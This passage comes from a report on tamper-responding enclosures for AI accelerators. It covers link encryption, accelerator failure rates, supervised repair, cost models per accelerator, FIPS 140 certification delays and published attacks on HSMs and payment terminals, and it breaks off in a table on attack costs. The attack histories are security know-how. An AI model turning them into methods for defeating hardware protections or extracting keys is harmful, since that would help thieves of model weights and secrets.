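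Dedicated encryption circuits add little delay. Petrie and Aarne recommend AES-GCM, a widely used method that combines data with a stream of random-looking bits. The circuit can prepare the stream before the data arrive, and the authentication code can follow separately. The method fails badly if the sender ever uses the same starting number twice with the same key, because an attacker may then be able to work out secret values. An enclosure that restarts after a soft alarm should therefore always establish new link keys, in case its counter has reset and starting numbers repeat.

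Petrie and Aarne propose that each device encrypt everything it sends under one key of its own and share that key with the devices approved to receive the data. A group of 72 devices then needs 72 keys, instead of the 2,556 it would need with a separate key for each pair. But an attacker who opens one enclosure before it erases its keys gets the key of every device that sends to it, and can read or forge their traffic. When one enclosure raises an alarm or stops communicating, the others should change their keys immediately.

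Some switches perform calculations on the data that passes through them, such as adding up results from many accelerators, and they have to decrypt the data first. These switches would need their own enclosures, or the operator would have to turn the feature off and accept slower training.

Current hardware already does much of the encryption. The H100 can encrypt its PCIe link, with some added delay, and modern network cards can encrypt up to 800 gigabits per second as the data pass through. VentureBeat reported that the Vera Rubin NVL72 also encrypts its NVLink traffic. If the enclosure surrounds a server with its own NVLink switches, encryption on the network cards may be enough, because all secret data leaving the enclosure go through them. A tray-sized enclosure in an older NVL72 would depend on whether its NVLink can encrypt, which the designer should confirm with Nvidia.

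Buyers will find it hard to check how well these features work. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) describe Nvidia's confidential computing as a set of proprietary components with undocumented functions and complex interactions between processor and accelerator. The operator also has to secure the network and storage outside the hardware-protected area, because the software layer of the reference design in Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* doesn't cover them.

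### When an accelerator fails inside

If accelerators fail independently at an annual rate *f*, the probability that none of *n* fails in *T* years is e^(−*fnT*). O'Gara and colleagues assume a working life of about three years. The table gives the probability that no accelerator in a sealed enclosure fails within three years, at three possible failure rates.

| Accelerators enclosed | 1% a year | 5% a year | 20% a year |
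|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 86% | 55% |
| 4 | 89% | 55% | 9% |
| 8 | 79% | 30% | 1% |
| 72 | 12% | 0.002% | Practically zero |

The middle rate is an assumption, but data from Meta's Llama 3 training make it plausible. Training was interrupted 466 times in 54 days on about 16,000 accelerators, which is roughly 20 interruptions per 100 accelerators per year. Many interruptions need only a restart, and others come from network equipment or software. If a quarter of them had required a new accelerator, the annual replacement rate would be about 5%. A designer should replace the assumed rate with one from repair records for the exact model, and add the failure rates of the host processors, network cards and pumps in the same enclosure.

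Spares make an enclosure more likely to last. At a failure rate of 5% a year, an enclosure that needs eight working accelerators has a 64% chance of lasting three years if it contains nine, 85% if it contains ten and 94% if it contains eleven. A rack that needs 72 and contains 90 has about the same chance as the enclosure with eleven. Larger enclosures therefore need proportionally fewer spares. The rack's spares equal 25% of the number it needs, compared with 38% for the smaller enclosure. These figures assume that spares wear out as fast as the other accelerators, but spares that stay switched off might last longer.

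Accepting a gradual loss of accelerators may be cheaper than installing spares. At the same failure rate, 86% of the accelerators still work after three years, and the average over the whole period is 93%, so the operator would lose 7% of the computing power without opening the enclosure. This works only if the software can handle groups of unequal size. Petrie and Aarne note that a failure is easier to work around in the NVL72, where every accelerator connects through central switches, than in the grids that link Google's TPU accelerators, where a failed chip disrupts the routes between its neighbours.

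Neither approach helps if a shared part fails. A failed pump, power converter or switch can stop all eight accelerators, so the designer should duplicate these parts or put them outside the enclosure. Power converters and the building's pumps can go outside fairly easily. The tamper controller has to stay inside, and its failure may look exactly like an attack.

### Reopening under supervision

Some operators will need to repair the hardware inside the enclosures. If 5% of accelerators fail each year, a site with 80,000 has 4,000 failures annually, or about 16 every working day. If each enclosure holds eight accelerators and is sent away for two weeks when one fails, about 1,200 accelerators are out of use at any time, or 1.5% of the total. With 72 in each enclosure, about 11,000 would be out of use, or 14%. Operators would need to repair rack-sized enclosures on site or open them only after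 several failures.

The type of barrier determines whether a repair is possible. Technicians cannot open a potted envelope and close it again. A case made of separate mesh panels could include one that technicians discard and replace. Radio sensing also permits repairs.

Regular access exposes the enclosure to dishonest maintenance engineers, as it did with early HSMs. In a safer procedure, the operator first moves the work elsewhere, and the controller then erases every key and clears the HBM before anyone touches the lid. People from at least two organizations with different interests watch the repair, compare the inside with photographs from the previous closing and check the replacement part. Afterwards, the manufacturer or a regulator issues a new identity key, so that outsiders can tell the repaired unit from the one they trusted before.

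Opening an enclosure that limits future use would normally destroy the accelerators, so the controller would have to accept a signed order that suspends the destruction during a repair. Because that order would be valuable to an attacker, it should work on only one device and for only a few hours, require signatures from several parties, and reach the controller through a connector on the enclosure itself, so that a remote hacker can't send it. If the parties can't agree on who signs, the enclosure should stay shut until the hardware is retired.

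For existing hardware, an enclosure around one eight-accelerator server, including its host processors and NVLink switches, looks like a better starting point than one around a single board or a whole rack. Only the network links need encryption, and a technician can swap the whole unit for repair. If the enclosure held a single board, NVLink would have to cross its wall. A 72-accelerator rack is almost certain to need opening for repairs, and a breach would expose all 72 accelerators instead of eight.

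### Prototypes for AI hardware

The closest published prototype is HETEE, described in *Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2019). It is a tamper-resistant box that contains ordinary accelerators and a small trusted computer. The server's processor sits outside the box and sends it encrypted jobs. The trusted computer decrypts them, runs them on the accelerators and encrypts the results. Attacks on the server's memory, such as TEE.fail, would therefore expose only encrypted data, as long as the job's owner doesn't decrypt anything there.

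Zhu and colleagues built part of this system from a programmable chip and Nvidia graphics cards. It reduced throughput by an average of 12.34% when running neural networks and 9.87% when training them. Overwriting 12 gigabytes of a card's memory to clear it between users took 44 milliseconds, but Zhu and colleagues warn that software may not reach every hidden buffer. Cutting the power was the most thorough method, but it took minutes.

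Zhu and colleagues propose an enclosure with locks, a wire mesh and self-destructing circuits, but they did not build it, and their experiments tested only the computing. Their performance figures come from cards with a small fraction of a B200's speed, connected over PCIe without NVLink, so the figures are a poor guide to how much the design would slow current hardware.

Staat and colleagues ran their radio sensor in a working server for ten days, though without AI accelerators at full heat. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that monitors an accelerator's power use, but it tests reporting rather than the enclosure.

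According to a job advertisement that jonathan h posted on LessWrong, at least one company, TamperSec, is developing complete enclosures for AI hardware to stop attackers from stealing weights or disabling limits built into chips. The advertisement mentions sensor layers and conductive traces, so the design probably includes some form of mesh. A job advertisement is weak evidence that a product works, so a prospective buyer should ask TamperSec for the size of the accelerators it has enclosed, their temperature at full load, the number of false alarms per machine-year, and an outside laboratory's report on attempts to get in through the coolant pipes.

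## Estimating the cost of adaptation

There appears to be no public itemized price for a Level 4 enclosure around AI accelerators, so a buyer has to estimate the cost from its parts. The estimate below is $2,400 to $32,000 per accelerator over three years, for hardware that costs $50,000 per accelerator without an enclosure. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about how many enclosures the manufacturer can sell and how much each one costs to build.

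### What existing modules sell for

The clearest prices for Level 4 modules are ten years old. *IBM Tweaks More Power Systems Peripherals* (Morgan, 2016) lists IBM's prices as $12,000 for the 4767 card and $9,250 for the older 4765. A July 2021 government price list from the IT reseller Sirius (2021) offers the one-port Crypto Express 7S, a mainframe version of IBM's cards, for $600.32 a month. That comes to about $21,600 over three years, though the fee may also cover some service. The US government price list from IBM (2024) does not list the 4767, 4769 or 4770 separately, perhaps because IBM sells the cards as features of its servers.

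These prices cover a processor, firmware, support and IBM's profit as well as the barrier, so scaling them up by surface area would be misleading. A server case has about 30 times the surface of an IBM card, and 30 times $12,000 is $360,000, nearly as much as the server itself might cost. A buyer could learn more from a quote for the ENFORCER, whose wall is closer in size to what an AI server needs, and from the price gap between a vendor's Level 3 and Level 4 modules, which shows roughly what the stronger protection adds.

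The flexHEG project has published one hardware cost figure. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues described an effort to build a proof of concept for less than $5,000 per unit, with the AI processor accounting for most of the cost. They did not intend the proof of concept to meet all their security requirements, so the figure is little help in estimating the price of a Level 4 enclosure.

### What development might cost

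Published budgets cover much more than an enclosure. Petrie and Aarne suggest $10 million to $100 million for a complete flexHEG system that works with leading accelerators. IFP, a US think tank, proposes a three-year public program of about $30 million for a similar system. The program would first aim to produce a prototype that works in a realistic setting, which industry would then have to turn into a product at its own expense.

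Petrie and Aarne also estimate the labor for each part of their project, which totals roughly 42 to 92 person-years. At an assumed $400,000 per person-year, that is $17 million to $37 million, which fits IFP's figure. Most of the labor goes into the guarantee processor and the software that checks workloads. The enclosure takes only 2 to 10 person-years, or $0.8 million to $4 million, but that estimate is for adapting existing seals, locks and cameras into a tamper-evident enclosure, which they think could be ready in one to three years.

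A tamper-responding enclosure would cost far more to develop, because the designer has to make a large mesh, get coolant through it and show that false alarms are rare. If a team of 20 works on it for three years at a cost of $24 million, and tooling, test hardware and laboratories cost another $6 million, the total is $30 million. If a team of 50 works for four years at a cost of $80 million, and the other items cost $20 million, the total is $100 million. The cases below use these two assumed budgets.

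Testing could require a lot of hardware. If a server costs $400,000, destroying ten in attack tests would cost $4 million, although broken or outdated accelerators would do for many of these tests. The 300 machine-years of testing for false alarms would occupy 300 such servers, worth $120 million, for a year. A developer is unlikely to buy them just for this, but an early customer could run the test on servers doing ordinary work, with the destructive response switched off.

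Validation fees hardly affect the total. NIST charges $19,000 to review a new Level 4 module, compared with $17,500 at Level 3. It charges a further $4,000 if a report takes extra time. The Level 4 fee was $10,000 in autumn 2021. The testing laboratory charges separately, and NIST's *Information on CST Lab Accreditation and Fees* (2016) refers vendors to each laboratory for its rates. If a vendor sold enclosures for 10,000 accelerators, even a laboratory bill of $1 million would add only $100 per accelerator.

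It is less clear who would pay for the development. IFP argues that companies are unlikely to build hardware for verifying AI use on their own, at least not soon enough. Petrie and Aarne expect companies to develop tamper resistance to protect model weights. Both could be right, because companies pay for secrecy, while limits on how they use their own hardware mostly benefit other people. A government that wants such limits might therefore save money by adding a disabling mechanism to an enclosure that companies already buy for secrecy.

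### The cost per accelerator

The added cost per accelerator over its working life is

C = D/N + E + T + R + P + B

- **D/N** is the development cost, including certification, divided by the number of accelerators that the design protects.
- **E** is the price of one enclosure, including assembly, divided by the number of accelerators inside.
- **T** is the cost of false trips. If an enclosure trips with probability *p* each year, the hardware lasts *L* years, and each trip costs a share *s* of the hardware's price *V*, then T = *pLsV*.
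- **R** is the cost of lost repairs. If accelerators fail at an annual rate *f* and nobody opens the enclosure, the average share of computing power lost over *L* years is 1 − (1 − e^(−*fL*))/(*fL*), and R is that share of *V*.
- **P** is the share of performance lost to encryption and other overhead, multiplied by *V*.
- **B** is the cost of battery service and inspections per accelerator.

The formula values lost computing at the price of the hardware, which is too low for an operator who also pays for the power and floor space of idle machines. It can overstate the cost of false trips, because it counts the full price even for an accelerator that is nearly due for retirement.

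Scale matters most for the first term, development. An assumed development cost of $50 million adds $50,000 per accelerator when spread over 1,000 accelerators, $500 over 100,000 and $50 over a million. A laboratory that wants to protect one small cluster would pay as much for development as for the accelerators. It would do better to use a guarded room, if it controls the building, or to share the development cost with other buyers.

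### A low and a high case

Both cases are for a tray that holds eight accelerators and their host processors, inside an enclosure the size of a server chassis. The accelerators share one set of security electronics, an arrangement that Petrie and colleagues allow for.

The table breaks down the price of the enclosure. All its figures are assumptions, and a designer should replace them with suppliers' quotes.

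| Part of the enclosure | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Case and mesh panels | $2,000 | $30,000 |
| Tamper controller, sensors, batteries and stored energy for the response | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Heat exchanger, pumps and power filters | $3,000 | $20,000 |
| Assembly, calibration and testing | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | $8,000 | $80,000 |

The mesh has the widest cost range because its price depends on what share of the manufactured meshes work. If the material for one enclosure costs $1,500 but only 5% of the meshes work, each working mesh costs $30,000. The low estimate assumes small panels that the manufacturer can test separately. Götte and Scheuermann point out that fine commercial meshes need special materials and advanced manufacturing, which makes them hard to afford in small numbers. Their rotating design uses a coarse circuit-board mesh, which is cheap.

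The next table gives the full cost per accelerator. Both cases assume that the tray costs $400,000 without an enclosure ($50,000 per accelerator) and stays in service for three years.

| Cost | Low-case assumptions | Low case | High-case assumptions | High case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | $30 million over 100,000 accelerators | $300 | $100 million over 10,000 accelerators | $10,000 |
| Enclosure and assembly | $8,000 per tray | $1,000 | $80,000 per tray | $10,000 |
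| False trips | 0.1% of enclosures a year; each trip costs 10% of the hardware's price | $15 | 1% a year; each trip destroys all eight accelerators | $1,500 |
| Lost repairs | 1% of accelerators fail each year | $740 | 10% fail each year, counting failures of shared parts | $6,800 |
| Lost performance | 0.5% | $250 | 5% | $2,500 |
| Battery service and inspection | One $200 visit a year | $75 | Four $500 visits a year | $750 |
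| **Total per accelerator** | | **$2,380** | | **$31,550** |
| **Share of the hardware's price** | | **4.8%** | | **63%** |

For a whole tray, the enclosure adds about $19,000 in the low case and $252,000 in the high case.

The low case is for an enclosure that only has to protect secrets. When a false trip erases the keys, the manufacturer inspects the tray and returns it to service, so the owner loses some time and pays for shipping. The high case is for an enclosure that enforces limits on future use by destroying its contents.

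Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if a regulation required it and 20% if there were high-level support. The low case is just within their 5% limit, while the high case is three times their 20% limit. However, their limits apply to the cost of the whole data center, including the building and power supply, so the enclosures would add a smaller percentage. If servers made up 60% of the total, for example, the enclosures would add 2.9% in the low case and 38% in the high case. Even the low case would then be too expensive for companies to adopt without a regulation or a customer who pays for the protection.

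### Which inputs matter most

Changing one input of the low case at a time to its high-case value gives the following increases:

| Input | Change | Increase per accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the enclosure | $8,000 to $80,000 | $9,000 |
| Failure rate | 1% to 10% a year | $6,060 |
| Accelerators protected | 100,000 to 10,000 | $2,700 |
| Lost performance | 0.5% to 5% | $2,250 |
| Development budget | $30 million to $100 million | $700 |
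| Service visits | One at $200 to four at $500 a year | $675 |
| False-trip rate | 0.1% to 1% a year | $135 |

The total depends most on the number of accelerators, because that number can vary much more than the table allows. If only 1,000 accelerators share the low-case development budget, the total rises from $2,380 to $32,080, slightly more than the high case. The price of the enclosure exceeds the development cost per accelerator once the design protects more than 30,000 accelerators in the low case, or 10,000 in the high case. A government that wants cheap enclosures could therefore begin by guaranteeing a large order. After that, spending on making the mesh easier to manufacture would probably save more than spending on most other improvements.

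Supervised reopening for repairs may save more than it costs. If an accelerator fails halfway through its three-year life and isn't replaced, the operator loses $25,000 worth of computing. Sending the tray away for two weeks costs about $5,100 in lost computing from all eight accelerators. If the warranty covers the replacement, the operator can therefore spend up to about $20,000 on witnesses, resealing and a new identity key before the repair costs more than it saves. The operator should first check that the enclosure doesn't void the warranty, since a chip maker may refuse to replace parts that someone else has sealed in.

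The formula covers only the average cost of false trips, which looks low in both cases. If a cooling failure in one room tripped 100 destructive enclosures at once, the owner would lose 800 accelerators worth $40 million. Across a fleet of 10,000, that is $4,000 per accelerator, nearly three times what the high case allows for false trips over three years. The owner needs insurance or a reserve for this, and an insurer would probably ask for evidence that one fault can't trip a whole room.

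### Retrofit, new tray or new chip

A designer can put an enclosure around an existing tray, work with a server maker on a new tray, or persuade a chip maker to build the protection into the chip's package. The table compares the costs and delays. The delays for retrofits and new chips come from Petrie and Aarne, and the other entries are judgements.

| Approach | Development cost | Enclosure cost per accelerator | Delay | Works with existing accelerators? |
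|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrofit | $30 million to $100 million | $1,000 to $10,000 | 2–4 years if integration is easy | Yes |
| New tray | Similar, but the server maker has to redesign trays for new accelerators anyway | Probably lower than for a retrofit | Perhaps 2–5 years | Only if someone moves them into the new tray |
| New chip | Probably hundreds of millions of dollars | Perhaps a few hundred dollars | 1–4 years to change the designs; 3.7–7.9 years to displace older chips | No |

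A retrofit has to fit the server maker's existing layout, so the designer pays for extra parts to get each pipe, power connector and network port through the enclosure wall safely. In a new tray, the server maker can bring all the connections to one side, leave room for the heat exchanger, and put the parts that fail most often outside the wall, where they can be repaired without opening the enclosure. A new tray will probably be better value than a retrofit for a buyer who can wait one product cycle.

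Protection in the chip's package needs far less material, and the chip maker can apply it on an existing high-volume production line, but the fixed cost is an obstacle. Suppose package-level protection costs $300 million to develop and adds $300 per chip, while a retrofit costs $30 million to develop and adds $1,000 per accelerator. Package-level protection then becomes cheaper only after about 390,000 accelerators, a number that few companies other than the leading chip makers could reach. Petrie and Aarne also mention reports that a major change to Nvidia's architecture takes three years from design to rollout.

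The delays in the table are measured to different endpoints. The delay for a retrofit ends when operators can install it. The longer delay for a new chip ends only when older accelerators are obsolete for frontier work, because until then anyone who wants to avoid the protection can use the older ones.

A retrofit designed for today's accelerators may also be ready just as operators are replacing them, if an enclosure takes two to four years to develop and an accelerator lasts about three. Designers should therefore build for the dimensions, heat and connections of trays one or two generations ahead, and use today's accelerators only for testing.

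### Certification and yearly hardware

A FIPS 140 certificate covers only the hardware versions listed in its entry, and chip makers now release a new accelerator generation about once a year. Validation takes longer than most gaps between generations. The IBM 4770, for example, has been in validation for more than 22 months.

Some of that time is spent waiting. The laboratory first has to pay NIST's fee, and NIST then assigns the report to a reviewer when it has the resources. After the laboratory had finished testing Private Machines' module, the module spent at least 215 days on NIST's list in 2020 and 2021, according to sec-certs' *ENFORCER R1*. The report waited 81 of those days for a reviewer and spent 99 in "coordination", when the laboratory and the reviewers settle questions.

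If a vendor submits a new accelerator enclosure on the day the accelerator goes on sale and validation takes 22 months, the certificate will arrive after the next generation has gone on sale and two months before the generation after that. An accelerator bought on the first day will then have 14 months of its three-year life left.

Waiting for certification costs far more than the fees. An accelerator that costs $50,000 and lasts three years loses about $1,400 of its value each month. Leaving it idle would waste $9,800 over 215 days or $30,600 over 22 months, and the second figure is almost as much as the whole high-case estimate. No operator would accept that, so a buyer who insists on a certificate would in practice run older accelerators or start work without one.

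Suppliers can also force hardware changes. Morgan reported in 2016 that IBM could no longer get the encryption chips for its older cards and had only 200 of those cards left worldwide. An enclosed AI server has far more parts that a supplier might discontinue or revise, including pumps, network cards and power converters. Each substitution inside the boundary could affect whether the certificate still applies.

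NIST has cheaper procedures for modules that change only a little. It charges nothing for some updates, $2,500 for several kinds of limited change and $5,500 for larger updates. If a new generation of accelerator is part of the validated module, the vendor should expect a full submission. If the vendor has excluded the accelerator from the validation, as Private Machines did with its motherboards, a smaller update might be enough. But the R1's security policy lists the permitted motherboards, so even an excluded component may need a new entry, and the laboratory might have to repeat its temperature tests if the new accelerator runs hotter.

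Frequent redesigns also raise the development cost per accelerator, because *N* in the cost formula counts only the accelerators that the vendor protects before a change forces new development. A vendor who encloses 30,000 accelerators a year and keeps the same $50 million design for three years spends about $560 per accelerator on development. If each year's generation needs an entirely new design, the figure is about $1,670.

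The most practical solution is to certify a small core that stays the same for years. It would contain the tamper controller, the key memory and the wall, with fixed internal dimensions and a fixed set of connectors. The vendor could ask the laboratory to test the wall before the accelerators it will hold exist, using 20 kilowatts of electric heaters inside, about twice the heat of eight B200s. Later models could go into the same enclosure if they produced no more than 20 kilowatts of heat. NIST would have to agree in advance that the vendor can replace the accelerators without a full submission, in addition to letting excluded accelerators run.

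A private buyer can instead write a contract that requires a certified core and, for each new accelerator generation, an attack test of the complete tray by an independent laboratory. If each test cost $1 million and the vendor enclosed 30,000 accelerators of that generation, testing would add about $33 per accelerator. The laboratory could also start as soon as the first engineering samples arrived, without waiting for a place in NIST's queue.

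## Judging how hard the enclosure is to defeat

Suppliers can quote a price for building an enclosure, but buyers have to infer the cost of defeating one because nobody publishes it. Their evidence is a few published attacks on related devices, mostly bank equipment, and the opinions of people who work on hardware security. In most of these attacks, the attackers got around the tamper sensors without having to defeat them.

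### The IBM 4758 and its software

In 2001, Cambridge researchers Mike Bond and Richard Clayton extracted keys from an IBM 4758 without touching the envelope. Banks ran the card with IBM's Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), a program that creates, combines and exports keys on command. IBM designed the CCA so that nobody could extract a secret key alone, but Bond and Clayton found a series of permitted commands that let one employee do it.

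*Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, from the University of Cambridge, describes an attack that required about 20 minutes with the card, one employee's permission to combine parts of keys, a $995 circuit board and about two days of computing. The attack could expose keys including those a bank uses to calculate its customers' PINs.

Bond's original plan was theoretical and would have been risky in a real bank, because it needed three sessions with the card, a week to a month apart, and each gave the bank another chance to notice. *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys* describes how Clayton and Bond reduced this to a single ten-minute session. Banks had strict controls, including regular audits and compulsory staff holidays, but they audited access to the card's software poorly. The people who wrote the audit rules may not have seen a reason to log the data leaving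 the card, because it was encrypted.

IBM had released a corrected version of the CCA by February 2002. Arnold (2002), in *Re*, a message from IBM to the Bugtraq security mailing list, added that nobody had reported a real attack using this method. The faults were in the specification of the commands, so a card that followed the specification was still vulnerable. The security processor in an AI enclosure would also have commands for loading licences, updating rules and approving repairs. A mesh would not protect against flaws in those commands.

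### Payment terminals that passed their evaluation

*Thinking Inside the Box* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2008) examined two certified PIN terminals used in British shops, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. The researchers bought two of each online for less than $20 apiece. Most of the tamper protection worked as intended and guarded the stored keys fairly well. But the customer's card details and PIN travelled unencrypted along a line that the sensors did not properly cover, and someone with basic technical skills and cheap equipment could record them. The researchers repeated the attack on a London shop's terminal for a BBC programme, with the owner's consent, and no alarm went off.

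The weakness came from decisions that different companies had made separately. Banks had chosen cheaper cards that could not encrypt the PIN. The chip on each card also held a copy of the magnetic strip's data, and some cash machines still accepted a card with only a strip. An industry insider told Drimer and colleagues that the individual modules of a closely related product met or exceeded best practice, but their designers had no guidance on how each module fitted into the whole. The specifications, test documents and Visa's additions ran to more than 3,600 pages, and no single document explained which part had to protect what.

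An AI server could fail in the same way if the enclosure's designer assumes that the server maker encrypts a link, while the server maker assumes that the link stays inside the enclosure. Drimer and colleagues propose a short document that lists every secret and every boundary it crosses, and states what each side of the boundary relies on the other to do. For an accelerator, the document would cover the weights from storage through the host processor to the HBM, and the signing keys from manufacture to disposal.

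The evaluation also failed. Visa's rules required the vendor to show either that defeating the sensors would cost more than $25,000 per terminal, or that planting a PIN-stealing bug would cost more than $25,000, take more than ten hours or be detected. Neither terminal met any of these four criteria. The manufacturer chooses and pays the testing laboratory, so it has a reason to pick the most lenient one, and the agencies that license laboratories appeared never to have revoked a license.

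The UK banks' trade association, APACS, had approved the Ingenico terminal on the basis of a secret report and refused to name the laboratory. APACS said the attack was harder than the researchers described and that criminals had simpler options. Under FIPS 140, vendors also choose and pay their laboratories, but government officials review every report.

### Later attacks on HSMs

Ledger's *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019) reports 14 vulnerabilities in an HSM from an unnamed major vendor. An attacker who controlled the server containing the HSM could take every secret key without a password and install a backdoor that survived a full firmware update. The vendor fixed the vulnerabilities. The HSM ran a ten-year-old version of the Linux kernel, which suggests how slowly firmware inside a sealed module can change.

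In 2025, outside testers got into Entrust's nShield Connect XC, an appliance with an HSM card inside a larger case. Entrust's *Understanding the nShield Connect Appliance Security Advisory, published August 28, 2025* (2025) states that the testers reached neither the card nor its keys, and that no customer has reported a real attack. If the vendor's account is right, the keys stayed safe when the outer layer failed, which supports putting a small sealed security module inside a larger enclosure.

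The same tests also cast doubt on tamper evidence. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59703* (2025), an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, records that someone with physical access could reach the appliance's internal parts without leaving a trace. NIST's *CVE-2025-59702* adds that an attacker with elevated privileges could falsify tamper events. An inspector who checked both the case and the event records might have found nothing wrong. Entrust issued a software update, but software can't strengthen a physical seal, so a buyer should ask what has changed on the outside of the case.

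Published attacks that go through a barrier are rarer. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues list only a few works on defeating tamper protection. One covers a bypass of tamper detection in integrated circuits, and another is the payment-terminal study. Immler's group drilled through capacitive covers, but those were its own prototypes. The table groups the main cases by attack route, including the 1980s bank modules whose weaknesses Anderson attributes largely to maintenance access.

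| Target | Route | Resources | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank security modules, 1980s | Round the sensors, during maintenance | An authorized engineer and two visits | The engineer could take the keys; makers moved the batteries outside |
| IBM 4758 with CCA, 2001 | Round the sensors, through permitted commands | One insider, up to 20 minutes, a $995 board and about two days | Secret keys exposed, envelope intact; IBM changed the commands |
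| Two payment terminals, 2008 | Round the sensors, to an exposed data line | Basic skills and cheap equipment | Card details and PINs exposed, but not the stored keys |
| Unnamed vendor's HSM, 2019 | Round the sensors, through firmware faults | A skilled team and control of the host server | Every key exposed, with a lasting backdoor |
| nShield appliance, 2025 | Through the outer case | Physical access; no published cost | Case open without a trace; inner HSM safe, according to Entrust |
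| Mesh of a current Level 4 module | Through the barrier | Unknown | No published success |

### How much the missing break proves

Petrie and Aarne make two claims about the best enclosures. Nobody has publicly broken the current Level 4 devices from IBM and Private Machines, and states can probably defeat the best enclosures anyway, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. (They note that someone did break an older IBM coprocessor, which probably refers to the 4758 and its software.)

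The first claim is more reassuring if researchers were likely to find and publish any weakness. Suppose a buyer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a module has a serious weakness. If researchers had an 80% chance of finding and publishing any such weakness, finding no published weakness should lower the buyer's estimate to about 17%. If they had only a 10% chance, the estimate should fall only to about 47%.

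For Level 4 modules, the lower figure is probably closer to the truth. Ledger says that security teams seldom evaluate HSMs, because the modules are expensive and sit in secure locations, and that there is "almost no independent information" about their security. A laboratory would also expect to ruin several modules during an evaluation. Even for payment terminals, which were cheap and common, Drimer and colleagues knew of no earlier open evaluation of any of the more than 200 types on sale in Europe. A criminal or an intelligence agency that defeated a module would have strong reasons to keep the attack secret.

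Researchers have little public documentation to start from. Staat and colleagues looked up the HSM behind Amazon's key-management service and found mention of little more than a hard metal case, a removable cover and a switch that triggers erasure.

The second claim is an expert judgement, and Petrie and Aarne describe no demonstration. Other evidence makes it plausible. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* points out that a state may have helped to design or manufacture the chip, know of secret weaknesses in the cryptography and already own the tools. It treats resisting a state that works openly as an "ambitious" goal. However, James Petrie worked on both papers, so they are not independent opinions.

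*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, observes that FIPS 140-3 was not designed explicitly with state attackers in mind, and lists a specification for resisting them as future work. According to Götte and Scheuermann, the basic construction of HSMs has changed little in two decades, so states have had plenty of time to study it. *Physical Tamper Resistance*, another version of Anderson's textbook chapter, opens with a remark by the cryptographer Brian Gladman that secret organizations are still far ahead of everyone else at building systems that survive misuse and partial failure. If he is right, they are probably ahead at attacking such systems too.

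A designer should therefore assume that a state with enough samples to practise on can defeat one enclosure, though it is much less certain that the state could afford to defeat thousands. An AI enclosure will probably also start out weaker than IBM's, because its wall needs more and larger openings.

### Should the design be secret?

Vendors have a reasonable case for secrecy. An attacker who doesn't know where the sensors are has to buy samples and ruin some of them to find out. Petrie and Aarne think attackers have more of an advantage in physical security than in cryptography, which may explain why secrecy is common in physical security. Hardware flaws are also hard to fix once they are published. IBM could send banks a new version of the CCA, but a vendor can't replace the mesh in 10,000 sealed enclosures that way.

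Kerckhoffs' doctrine of 1883, the classic argument against secrecy, holds that a system's security should depend on its key and not on the obscurity of its design (summarized in Clayton (2002), *Using Low-cost Cryptographic Hardware to "Rob a Bank"*). An attacker with samples can recover the design anyway. *Physical Design Obfuscation of Hardware* (2019) calls access to more than one chip a basic problem for tamper protection, and cites a successful attack on a security chip with strong defences as an example. Erasing the keys does not stop anyone from studying the circuit, as the paper also notes, so an attacker can still learn how the design works from a sample that has detected the intrusion and erased itself.

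IBM's experience suggests that an enclosure can remain hard to defeat even when much about its design is public. According to the University of Cambridge account, there was a great deal of public documentation about the 4758's protection and no known physical attack that would reveal the keys. Götte and Scheuermann go further and assume that the attacker knows every detail of their rotating mesh and can spend months on one device.

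Hiding the design also adds to the cost of developing an attack but hardly at all to the cost of repeating it, because an attacker has to discover the design only once. A track layout that varies from unit to unit adds to the cost of every attack. It is probably best to publish the design and keep the random details of each unit secret, such as its track layout and sensor calibration. Publication may be unavoidable for a treaty, since neither side will trust a sealed box that only the other side understands.

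### What a perfect mesh would leave open

Firmware is the most worrying route for a large fleet, because an attack that works over the network takes almost no effort to repeat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that a single guarantee processor is easier to protect physically than thousands of small blocks, but it is also a single point of failure. The rules can be faulty even if the code is sound. Petrie and Aarne give the examples of a workload that the processor misclassifies and a hidden device that joins two supposedly separate clusters.

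Cables can leak secrets through variations in power use, timing or radio emissions, and even a very slow leak matters if it reveals a key. At one bit per hour, a 256-bit key would leak in less than 11 days, while leaking a large model's weights would take hundreds of millions of years. The designer can filter the power supply and replace keys often, but the key that proves the device's identity has to last for years, so it needs the most protection. For a scheme that authenticates only some messages, Petrie and Aarne advise running the encryption circuits all the time, so that their activity doesn't reveal which messages are authenticated.

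An AI accelerator also has to send out information, and every answer a model gives reveals something about the model. A barrier cannot limit this, so the designer needs to separately restrict what leaves through the permitted interface. *AI Security Priorities* notes that decades of cryptographic research support the safety of an HSM's operations, but that no equivalent exists for a device that runs AI models.

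A supply-chain attack can happen before anyone closes the enclosure. Inspectors can look for parts replaced in some of the units by cutting open random units from the production line and comparing them with the drawings. That won't help if the weakness is in the drawings, since every unit will match. Petrie and Aarne also worry that a state could plant a fault that disables accelerators on a signal or quietly corrupts their results. They compare quiet corruption to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges.

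Finally, whoever holds the keys that sign firmware, licences and repair orders doesn't need to touch the mesh. Suppose each key holder has a 5% chance of being corrupt. If one holder can sign alone, the risk is 5%. If any three of five must sign, it falls to about 0.12%, but only if their loyalties are independent. Five employees of one company, or five officials of one government, would not meet that condition. The software also has to enforce the rule properly, which the CCA did not.

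### One device or ten thousand

An attacker pays *F* once to develop an attack, then *m* for each device. Defeating *n* devices costs *F* + *nm*. Suppose *F* is $1 million, *m* is $10,000 and each enclosure holds one accelerator worth $50,000. Defeating one device then costs $1.01 million, and defeating 10,000 costs $101 million.

| Purpose | Devices | Cost of the attack | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
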